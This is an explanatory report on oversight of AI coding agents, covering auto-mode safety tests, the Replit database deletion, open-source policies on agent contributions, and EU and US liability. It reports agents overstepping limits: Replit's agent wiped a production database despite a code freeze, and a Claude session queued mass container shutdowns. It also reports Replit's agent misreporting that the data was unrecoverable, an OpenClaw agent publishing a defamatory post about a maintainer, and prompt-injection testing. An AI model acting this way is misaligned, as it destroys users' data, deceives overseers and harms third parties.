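Adding the testers' judgment to auto mode would have stopped just six more commands. The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is strong evidence against relying on prompts for every action. It's weaker evidence about how a senior engineer would respond to a command to delete a database they're responsible for, because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also designed the study, chose the commands, and sells the product that did well.

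Results from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence has a different weakness, because the developers chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude with Codex by testing whether hostile instructions in web pages and other material could make an agent harm its user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode. Trajectory Labs ran the test through a browser connection it had built, without the safeguards in either company's own browser tools. OpenAI had released a new version of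 Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Anthropic also reports actions that auto mode blocked when its own staff used it. In one long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of chips. A developer who was away from the computer during such a session could not have refused these actions.

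Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An employer can leave auto mode on for routine work and add ask rules for the few commands that could do serious damage. Developers would then see far fewer prompts and have more reason to read them.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit is an online service where people build and publish apps by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app with Replit. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted the app's production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

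Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may make changes, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still ran the destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. It then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it manually, Fortune (2025) reported. He told the magazine that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

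The agent also wrote that it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own behavior is only more generated text, so it's poor evidence of the cause. The way Replit stored data explains more, because testing and the live app shared one database, which the agent had permission to change. SaaStr had assumed that they used separate databases.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced changes within days:

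- separate databases for development and production, created automatically
- better tools for restoring earlier versions
- a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything
- access for the agent to Replit's documentation, so that it can give correct advice about recovery

The separation of databases was still in beta when Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described it, but it is now standard. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read most apps' production data through a read-only copy but can't modify the production database.

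Publishing an update still carries some risk. If the agent has deleted a column from the development database, publishing deletes it from the live one too. Replit warns about changes that could remove data, offers a temporary copy for testing and waits for the user's approval. A user who approves without reading the warning could still lose data.

SaaStr noted that the new planning mode still did not enforce a code freeze. A freeze written in the chat is an instruction to the model, while a permission is enforced by the software around it. Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction. In auto mode, the second model treats a request such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions, but the request can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic advises users who want a guarantee to write a deny rule.

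Lemkin ran SaaStr, so he didn't need anyone's approval to use the agent. Replit hosted the agent, the app and the database, so it could separate the databases for customers who had never thought about the problem. A provider whose agent runs on a laptop can change the harness, but it can't reorganize the databases of every company whose developers use the agent.

### Anthropic and OpenClaw

Providers can also limit use through price. Until April 4, 2026, Claude Pro and Max subscribers could use OpenClaw within their plan's monthly allowance. Anthropic then began charging them separately for that use. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) quotes the reason Anthropic gave in an email to customers: "These tools put an outsized strain on our systems".

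A fixed monthly price works for the provider if most customers use much less than their allowance, but an agent that runs day and night can use all of it. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher than before. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, one self-described demanding user puts the new cost at $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 over 30 days.

Capacity may have been the main reason, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest. It said in its email that it was prioritizing its core products, and one of these, Claude Code, competes with OpenClaw for some work. Peter Steinberger, who by then worked for OpenAI, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

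In May, Anthropic partly reversed the change and gave subscribers a separate monthly credit for outside harnesses, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to win the heaviest users over to Codex.

None of the published reasons for the decision concerned employers, but it probably affected unapproved use at work. It reached developers at many companies on the same day, which no single employer's ban could have done. Some developers may have stopped using OpenClaw or switched to another model. Those who kept using it heavily with Claude faced a bill they might want their employer to pay, and an expense claim could reveal their use of the tool.

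Anthropic's decision was also a blunt control, since it applied equally to a hobbyist with an isolated test machine and an employee with access to customer data. Anyone willing to pay could continue as before.

### Who can stop a running agent, and how fast

According to figures attributed to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 58% of organizations monitor their AI agents and 37% can stop one. The gap is believable because monitoring may require only a log, while stopping an agent requires authority over an account or a machine. But organizations can report only on the agents they know about, and "stop" could mean anything from closing an account to interrupting a command halfway through.

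The association's other results suggest that many organizations have trouble limiting agents even when they know about them. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that agents exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organizations. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, commissioned that survey. In another survey, only one organization in five had a formal process for retiring agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*. Agents that are no longer used may therefore keep their passwords and access.

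OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system can stop the model output of an internal job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The table compares this with the controls available to others.

| Who acts | What they can stop | Time after the decision | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The agent's current task | Seconds, if at the computer | Effects of commands already run |
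| Employer, through the company's Claude account | Auto mode or particular commands | Usually up to an hour | Private accounts and other agents |
| Employer, through central laptop policy | The same, on company laptops | Up to 30 minutes | Home computers and other agents |
| Anthropic | Auto mode, or a plan's use with outside harnesses | Not published | Manual approval, or use through other plans and providers |
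| OpenAI, for its internal jobs | The model's output | Up to 35 seconds | Possibly a command that is already running |

The employer's times come from how often Claude Code checks for new settings. An agent that runs one command every ten seconds can run three more before OpenAI's limit and 360 in an hour. An employer that needs to act quickly would do better to close the company login or remove the agent's access to the cloud account.

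Even a 35-second halt leaves an agent enough time to delete a database, so a fast halt can't replace narrow permissions. It is more useful when an agent is carrying out a long series of harmful actions, such as working through hundreds of servers. All the times in the table also start when somebody decides to act, so the speed of the halt hardly matters if an agent does something wrong on a Friday evening and nobody looks at the logs until Monday.

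OpenAI has advantages over an ordinary employer here because it runs the models, the computers and the internal jobs, and knows which jobs exist. A company whose developer uses a private account on a home computer may have no way to shut the agent off, though it can still close the work accounts that the agent uses.

### Should employers rely on the provider?

The case for doing so is strongest for small firms. A firm of 15 people with no security staff will probably never write deny rules, but a good default protects it anyway. Defaults also apply to agents that an employer doesn't know about. If auto mode is as much better than hurried approval as Anthropic's tests suggest, the August change may have prevented more damage from unapproved use than most company policies have.

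A provider can only limit the use of products it controls. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and a developer who runs one on a laptop, as OpenClaw allows, needs no account that a provider could close. Developers can also switch easily between commercial providers, as OpenAI's campaign for Anthropic's dissatisfied customers showed, so a provider that imposes an unpopular limit may lose the users it most wanted to restrain.

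Commercial pressure can also weaken limits. Anthropic says company customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, and agents that work longer without interruption use more of the service Anthropic sells. The test with 1,053 people gives a reasonable safety argument for auto mode, but an employer can't assume the provider's next change will also make its systems safer.

In its February study, Anthropic advised policymakers not to require human approval for every agent action, because that would slow work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic would benefit commercially if policymakers followed this advice, although its later results support it. A better rule might require that a person can see what an agent is doing and intervene in time, but outsiders would find that harder to check than whether the agent asks for approval.

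Providers also don't know enough about each company. Auto mode's second model may not recognize that a server with an ordinary name runs the payroll, or that a contractor is allowed to receive a certain file. Administrators can specify which repositories and services it should trust and which locations are sensitive, and they can fix the starting mode for all their developers so that a new default doesn't change it. They can do both only for the accounts and laptops they manage.

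## Open-source maintainers and contributions written by agents

An open-source project usually can't control how its contributors work. Anyone can copy the code, change it with any tool and open a pull request, which maintainers, often volunteers, then review. Maintainers who distrust an agent can't remove it from contributors' computers, as a company could from its own laptops, so they can only refuse what the agent produces.

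### Four written policies

| Project | Rule | Main reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo, a version of Linux | No contributions made with AI language tools | Copyright, quality and ethics | Adopted in April 2024 |
| LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers | Any tool, but a person must read the result and answer for it | Reviewers' time | In force since early 2026 |
| Linux kernel, the core of the operating system | Contributors must label AI-assisted changes | Maintainers want to know how to review a change | Introduced in spring 2026, gone by November |
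| curl, a program for transferring files | No payment for reports of security flaws | Invented reports | In force since the end of January 2026 |

Gentoo banned AI code about a year before coding agents became a recognizable product. Its council approved the ban unanimously, as Michał Górny announced in *AI policy approved* (2024). heise online's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code* reports that Górny thought language models could help people who knew what they were doing, but didn't trust every contributor to use them well. His ethical objections included AI's energy use and its effect on IT workers.

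Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) bans contributions made with AI but still allows the project to distribute software that other people wrote with AI. Most of what Gentoo's users run comes from other projects, including the Linux kernel, so the ban does not prevent them from running code written with AI.

LLVM's policy permits any tool as long as there is "a human in the loop". Contributors must read and review everything a model wrote before they ask anyone else to. LLVM treats them as the authors and expects them to answer questions during the review. It advises newcomers to start with small changes they fully understand. The project's council accepted the proposal after finding broad support, and Kleckner was still discussing the final wording in mid-January (*Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, 2026).

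A reviewer can test whether a contributor understands a change by asking about it, without having to prove which tool the contributor used. But the contributor can paste the question into a model and send back its answer. LLVM's rule probably works best on people who want to keep contributing to the project, since they have a reputation there to lose.

#### The kernel's disclosure label

The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" label for agent-assisted contributions lasted about half a year. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written policy at a maintainers' meeting in late 2025 and promised to draft one, without committing to enforce it. The resulting document, released with Linux 7.0, asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and the model.

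By July, maintainers were arguing about the labeling requirement. One proposal shortened the label to "LLM" on the grounds that naming models gave their makers free advertising. Corbet (2026) wrote in *coding-assistants* that at least one maintainer was deleting the labels before accepting changes. In the Linux kernel mailing list's *Documentation* thread, Jeff Layton wanted to drop the requirement because the data was "flawed at best" and nobody had explained what it was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that it already helped him with many changes. Others on the list used the information to decide how, and how urgently, to review a change, but they needed it only when the change arrived, not in the permanent record.

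In October Levin proposed removing the label. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the upcoming Linux 7.3 carried the label, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors did not know about the requirement and others ignored it. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the label. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page asked for it in September but no longer did by early November.

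LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI-written code caused a defect. That is a real loss, but the labels were already unreliable. If most AI-assisted commits had no label, comparing labeled and unlabeled code would have put most of the AI's mistakes in the unlabeled group. The post also quotes a report that maintainers still want contributors to describe their use of AI in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes.

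The Linux kernel project kept its rules on who is responsible for contributed code. A person must review AI-generated code and sign a statement that they have the right to submit it, and an agent may not sign for them.

#### The end of curl's payments

In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, announced the end of a program that had paid people for finding security flaws in curl since April 2019. The program had led to about 87 confirmed flaws and cost more than $100,000, he told The Stack. That is about $1,150 per flaw, not counting the time curl's security team spent reading reports that turned out to be wrong. AI had made convincing reports easy to write.

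Curl stopped paying for bug reports because rewards gave people too strong an incentive to "make up" problems, according to the new policy quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. The project still welcomes valid reports. According to the website CoClaw, curl moved its reporting back to HackerOne, a service for handling such reports, in February but did not bring back the payments.

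Unlike the other three projects, curl did not have to decide what counts as AI assistance or find out who had used it. Its change affects careless people and careless agents alike, but also honest researchers who relied on the money. Any reports they stopped submitting would be hard to count.

### How often maintainers accept agents' changes

In several studies, maintainers accepted most changes written by agents, though less often than changes by people. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects merged 83.8% of pull requests made with Claude Code and 91.0% of those made without it, so they rejected the agent-made ones 1.8 times as often. Most of these rejections were for reasons related to the project, such as the change being too large or someone else having already made it, rather than for faulty code.

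*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) points out that the human pull requests in that comparison came from the same authors and projects as the agent-written ones. This makes the comparison fairer, but it limits the sample to developers who also contributed without an agent. Maintainers may be less willing to accept changes from an agent that a stranger has left running.

Results vary widely between agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) compared five agents and found average acceptance rates of 83% for Codex and 45% for GitHub Copilot. Changes to documentation were accepted more often than changes to what a program does. But Claude ranked first in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), although people used it in larger and more complex projects.

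Acceptance rates are also a poor measure of quality, because some changes get much more review than others. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) started with 11,048 closed pull requests by agents, narrowed them to 9,799 that people had reviewed, and examined 717 closely. Changes by Codex and Cursor were typically merged with very little discussion, while Copilot and Devin more often worked through a reviewer's comments. Codex's high acceptance rate could therefore reflect better code, easier tasks or less careful reviewers.

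*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers more than 33,000 pull requests by five agents in projects with over 100 stars. Among the pull requests that reviewers actively discussed, most rejections were for duplicates, failed builds and unwanted features. An automatic test can catch a failed build with almost no effort from the maintainer. But only someone who knows the project's plans can judge whether a feature is wanted, so maintainers would still have to do that even if agents wrote better code.

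It would help maintainers to know in advance which proposals will take up the most time. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, tried to predict this from what is available when somebody opens a pull request. They could predict acceptance well, with F1 scores above 0.95. F1 combines two shares: how many of the predicted acceptances were right, and how many of the actual acceptances the program found. But a high score is easier to get when most proposals succeed. If projects accept 80%, a program that always predicts "accepted" scores

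2 × 0.8 × 1 ÷ (0.8 + 1) ≈ 0.89

The number of comments and the time to merge were much harder to predict, because they depended largely on the reviewers and how each team worked. Both are also rough measures of effort. For example, a pull request can wait weeks without anyone looking at it.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

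In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for the refusal. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code contributions, to reduce the burden on volunteers. He had also set this task aside to help beginners learn, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to make the change. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth merging, whoever submitted it.

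Shambaugh informally estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then published, and later withdrew, an article containing quotes from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up.

The agent's operator came forward in mid-February but remained anonymous, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces part of the operator's account. The agent looked for bugs, proposed fixes and wrote a blog about its work. When it told the operator about comments from maintainers, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask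 me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

Outsiders can't confirm that denial. Shambaugh examined the agent's GitHub activity on his blog, The Shamblog, and found that the agent published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work. The pattern suggests that nobody was directing each step, but the operator could still have told the agent beforehand to hit back at critics. The operator left the agent running for six more days, then deleted the machine it ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

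The operator had followed some of the usual security advice. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. This isolation did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent could use one of those accounts to publish whatever it wrote. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single provider could see everything the agent did.

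Matplotlib's maintainers used their control over merging as intended and kept the agent's code out of the library. They could also block the agent's account from their project, but they had no power over its blog. GitHub hosted both the account and the blog and could have shut down both. Days after the attack, the agent was still proposing changes to other projects.

Shambaugh wants rules that make agents traceable to their operators and require platforms to enforce this. Such rules might have revealed sooner who was responsible, and an operator whose name is on the account has more reason to read what the agent publishes. But human contributors could lose their anonymity if GitHub had to check everyone's identity to find the agents.

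### Cheap proposals and volunteer reviewers

A maintainer can keep bad code out by refusing it, but even a refusal takes time. Suppose a volunteer has five hours a week and a proper review takes half an hour, which allows ten reviews. If 40 proposals arrive, spending two minutes on each to choose the best takes 80 minutes. That leaves 220 minutes, enough for seven reviews instead of ten, and the other 33 proposals get no proper review.

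A volunteer maintainer could keep up by reviewing less carefully, but review before merging would then start to fail as a safeguard, much as permission prompts did in Anthropic's test. A ban like Gentoo's lets maintainers close a proposal quickly, without discussing its quality, when the use of AI is obvious, but it helps little when the contributor hides it.

GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, published the day after the attack on Shambaugh, compared the situation to the flood of newcomers to online forums in the 1990s. It argued that the effort required to contribute used to discourage people who weren't seriously interested, but also shut out people with something to offer.

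The next day, GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced that projects could turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators. In June, GitHub let projects limit how many pull requests an outsider could have open at once, and soon afterwards let them close their issue trackers to outsiders, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026).

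These settings save time by stopping proposals before a maintainer has to read them. Limiting pull requests to collaborators would have blocked MJ Rathbun, but also the beginners for whom Shambaugh had written up the task. A limit on open pull requests is less restrictive and still stops one account from submitting hundreds, though it works less well against someone with many accounts.

GitHub reports that developers now merge more than 90 million pull requests a month, up from about 25 million in January 2023. These figures show how much the work has grown, but they leave out the bad changes maintainers had to reject. Vincent Koc, a maintainer of OpenClaw, said the project had built its own bots to fight spam before GitHub offered these tools.

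### Maintainers who want agents

Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, rejects rules against particular tools. In the October debate he called the idea of forbidding AI for certain tasks "idiotic" and said that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. His position on responsibility is close to LLVM's.

The kernel's instructions also require an agent that finds a nontrivial bug to try to reproduce it, write a fix and test the fix, then leave the result for a person to send. Maintainers may ignore a report of a bug that nobody has reproduced. Requiring a working test is more useful than asking for a disclosure label, because the maintainer can run the test without trusting the contributor. An agent can still test the wrong thing, and the instructions can't stop someone from letting an agent send its own reports.

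The kernel developers also use AI to review code. In *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, Posch (2026) reports that they have funding to use Meta's models and run several leading models on each change to filter out problems that a model has invented. This could give volunteers more time for questions that only they can answer, such as whether the project wants a feature. But different models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers.

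Posch also writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, but gives no count. Robbes and colleagues found traces of agents in more than a fifth of active GitHub projects, which makes a general ban look unlikely. Many of those projects probably have no written policy, and their maintainers decide on each pull request individually.

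## Who the law makes responsible for an agent an employer did not approve

Open-source maintainers can refuse an agent's work without deciding who was responsible for it. When an agent does damage inside a company, regulators and courts have to decide who is responsible, mostly under laws written before coding agents existed.

In an invented example, an online furniture shop in Ireland asks a developer to remove duplicates from its customer database. Without telling anyone, the developer signs in to a coding agent with a private subscription and runs it on a company laptop, where a saved login gives it access to the live database. On Monday morning the agent deletes 8,000 records that were not duplicates. While trying to fix an error, it also posts a file with the names, addresses and orders of 2,000 customers to a public code repository. The developer notices within minutes but tells no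 one. The shop's managers first hear about the agent on Thursday morning, when a customer complains.

### Is the shop a deployer?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides most of its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In the example, the provider is the company that sells the agent. A deployer is a person or organization "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional.

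The developer was doing the employer's work, so the use was not personal even though the subscription was private. The deployer must therefore be the employer, the developer or both. The definition of a deployer doesn't address cases where the employer is unaware of the tool.

The argument for holding the employer responsible is that a company acts through its employees, and the legal definition of who is responsible doesn't require the company to know about the agent or approve it. If ignorance were an excuse, a firm that never checked its laptops would have fewer duties than one that did. Data protection law supports the same conclusion. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, presumes that employees who handle personal data as part of an organization's activities do so under its control. It makes an exception for an employee who takes the data for private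 purposes, such as starting a rival business.

On the other hand, "authority" suggests some power to decide how a system is used, which is hard for an employer to exercise over a tool nobody has mentioned. The argument that the employer is not the deployer is stronger if it had banned such agents and enforced the ban. But that argument would make the developer the only deployer, with a duty to support staff training despite having no staff. The employer seems more likely to count as the deployer when an employee uses the agent for assigned work on the company's own systems.

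For now, the answer matters little because the act requires little of most deployers. Their main general duty concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. The act originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", according to the amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

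A company that officially uses any AI system, even a customer service chatbot, is a deployer of that system and has the AI literacy duty even if it never approved a coding agent. Sensible training would cover private accounts and saved logins. But the duty covers people who use AI on the organization's behalf, so a company with no approved AI could argue that it had nobody to train.

### High-risk uses and the new dates

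The AI Act places much heavier duties on uses it classes as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants, evaluating workers and judging whether a person is creditworthy. Cleaning up a customer list does not count as high-risk, however much damage it causes, because the classification depends mainly on a system's purpose rather than on what it can access.

If the developer also asks the agent to rank applicants for a job at the shop, the high-risk rules will cover that use once they apply. A deployer must then follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the applicants that it is using the system. A company that doesn't know about the agent would break several of these rules on the first day. Even a company that did know could not meet the six-month requirement with OpenClaw's built-in audit record,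 which lasts 30 days.

The shop might become a provider. Under the act, anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, including technical documentation. The original provider normally has to help, but under the 2026 amendments it doesn't have to if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The shop could therefore lose that help because of a sentence in the terms of a private subscription that it has never seen.

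Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed the high-risk rules. The *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also lists new bans that took effect in December 2026.

| Date | What applies | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | AI literacy duty and the first bans | The shop should support training if it is a deployer |
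| July 27, 2026 | Weaker literacy duty | The shop need not ensure a particular level |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI for intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | None |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | Relevant if the agent ranks applicants |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys | None |

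### Data protection law applies now

The shop has more immediate problems under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The organization that decides why and how to use personal data is the "controller". The shop is the controller of its customer database, whether or not it is the deployer of the agent.

The shop may have broken the GDPR before the agent deleted anything. When another company processes personal data for a controller, the controller needs a contract that sets out what that company may do with the data. The developer's private subscription did not give the shop such a contract, but the agent sent customer records to the provider as soon as it read them.

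The deletion and the publication are both personal data breaches, because the definition covers accidental loss as well as unauthorized disclosure. A controller has to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to customers is high, the controller also has to tell them.

It is unclear whether the shop became aware when the developer did. If it did, the 72 hours ran out on Thursday morning, just as the complaint arrived. If the 72 hours started with the complaint, the shop still has time. A company can reduce the risk of missing the deadline by making it safe for employees to report their own mistakes, which is difficult if they expect to be dismissed for using the agent at all.

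The European Commission has proposed requiring companies to report only high-risk breaches and giving them 96 hours to do so. That change was not yet law in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

#### Can the shop blame the developer?

In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about a German property company, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can be fined for violations by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if management didn't know about them. But the regulator must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

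The second ruling, *juris* (2024), concerned compensation. A lawyer objected to advertising from a legal database company but kept receiving it. The company suggested that an employee had failed to follow instructions. The court held that a controller can't avoid liability just by pointing to a mistake by someone under its authority.

The shop's best defense is a 2023 ruling about an attack on Bulgaria's tax agency. The court held that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. The shop would therefore have to explain why a developer could delete live customer records from a laptop without anyone else's approval. Fines for inadequate security can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, although a small shop would normally pay far less.

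After OpenClaw became popular, the law firm Steptoe advised companies to consider explicit rules against unapproved AI tools, particularly for work with personal or confidential data. It also recommended training and a cybersecurity review. A written rule helps a company show that it took the risk seriously, but it is weak evidence of good security if the company's database accepts any command from any developer.

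### Employers' liability for work done badly

A customer could also sue under ordinary civil law. In many countries, an employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. English courts ask whether the wrongful act was closely connected with what the employee was authorized to do, and Irish and American courts use similar tests.

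A ban on the agent may not protect the employer from liability here. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus and overturned it, although the company had forbidden its drivers to obstruct other buses. The company was still liable because the driver had been doing his job. The developer at the shop was also doing assigned work, and using an unapproved agent looks like a forbidden way of doing it.

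The UK Supreme Court reached the opposite result in a 2020 case against the supermarket chain Morrisons. An auditor had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, and the court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. A well-meaning developer who uses an unapproved agent therefore exposes an employer to more vicarious liability than a malicious developer might.

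This kind of liability makes the employer responsible for the employee's wrongdoing, so the customer first has to show that the developer was careless. This leaves a large gap, because an agent is not an employee or a legal person, and its mistake doesn't count as anyone's fault unless a person should have prevented it. Giving an agent a login that can delete live records, with no backup or review, is probably careless. The customer's case would be much harder if the developer had used a restricted login and the agent had bypassed the restriction through an unknown flaw.

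The employer could try to recover its own losses from the developer, but few employees could pay for the damage. It could more easily discipline or dismiss the developer.

### Claims against the provider

The agent's provider has a contract with the developer, not the employer. Terms for personal accounts usually limit what the provider will pay, and the employer would have trouble enforcing a contract it never signed.

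The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof that they were careless. It covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under it. It covers the loss of data only if nobody uses the data professionally, so it doesn't cover the 8,000 deleted records. The publication of the other 2,000 customers' details was a loss of privacy, which the directive doesn't cover as such. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires the provider to secure its product, but an agent can delete the wrong records even if the product has no flaw that a hacker could exploit.

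The European Commission's proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for such a law. The directive might have done little for the shop's customers, who would still have had to show what went wrong between a developer, an employer and a provider.

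### The White House Accord

If the shop were in Ohio, its duties would come mainly from state law and ordinary civil liability. Every US state requires companies to report certain data breaches, but many of these laws cover only specific kinds of information, such as Social Security or bank account numbers. The published names, addresses and furniture orders might not count, and neither would the deleted records.

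The best-known federal initiative of 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, doesn't apply to the shop. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. President Trump published the accord on September 29, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The signatories agreed to controls on their most advanced models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary but "morally binding", and that legislation may follow. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". In early December, the White House set a December 31 deadline for hiring outside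 auditors.

An ordinary employer has promised nothing under the accord and has no advanced models to audit. By contrast, the Chinese notices about OpenClaw went directly to organizations whose staff might use it. Microsoft and Amazon, which also sell coding agents, are not among the accord's six signatories. The accord could still help the Ohio furniture shop if an audit led a signatory to make its agent safer. But an auditor who examines a model at Anthropic or OpenAI won't discover that the shop lets every developer delete customer records.

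### What the SAFE AI Act would change

On November 19, 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat), Don Beyer (Democrat) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. If Congress passed it, the act would legally require companies that develop the most advanced AI to produce safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stricter rules.

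According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would also make AI developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It was still a discussion draft on December 4. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 if it became law on January 1, 2027.

In the example, the provider might then have to compensate the shop's customers whose details the agent published, if the provider also developed the model. Those customers had no part in the decision to use the agent, so they look like third parties. The shop's position is less clear. A shop that had bought the agent would be the provider's customer, but a shop whose developer used a private account has no contract with the provider and could argue that it is a third party too. Congress would need to define "third party" carefully, or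 an employer could be better protected for an agent it had never approved than for one it had bought.

The argument for holding AI developers liable is that only they can change how a model behaves, and they can spread the cost of accidents across millions of users. They also know more about the model's failures than an employer such as a furniture shop does. Liability would give them a reason to test for unwanted deletions before release, instead of leaving each employer to discover them.

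The main argument against making the provider liable is that the employer controls the database. If the provider pays for every accident, the employer has less reason to restrict its developers' logins. Amazon's interruption in December 2025 would raise the same dispute, because the agent chose to delete the environment but a misconfigured role allowed it to. Courts could divide the cost between the provider and the employer according to what each could have prevented. That would give both a reason to be careful, but it would make lawsuits slower and more expensive.

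Liability would also be hard to apply to open-weight models. A programmer may run a modified copy on a laptop, with a harness made by someone else, and the model's original developer can't see or update that copy.

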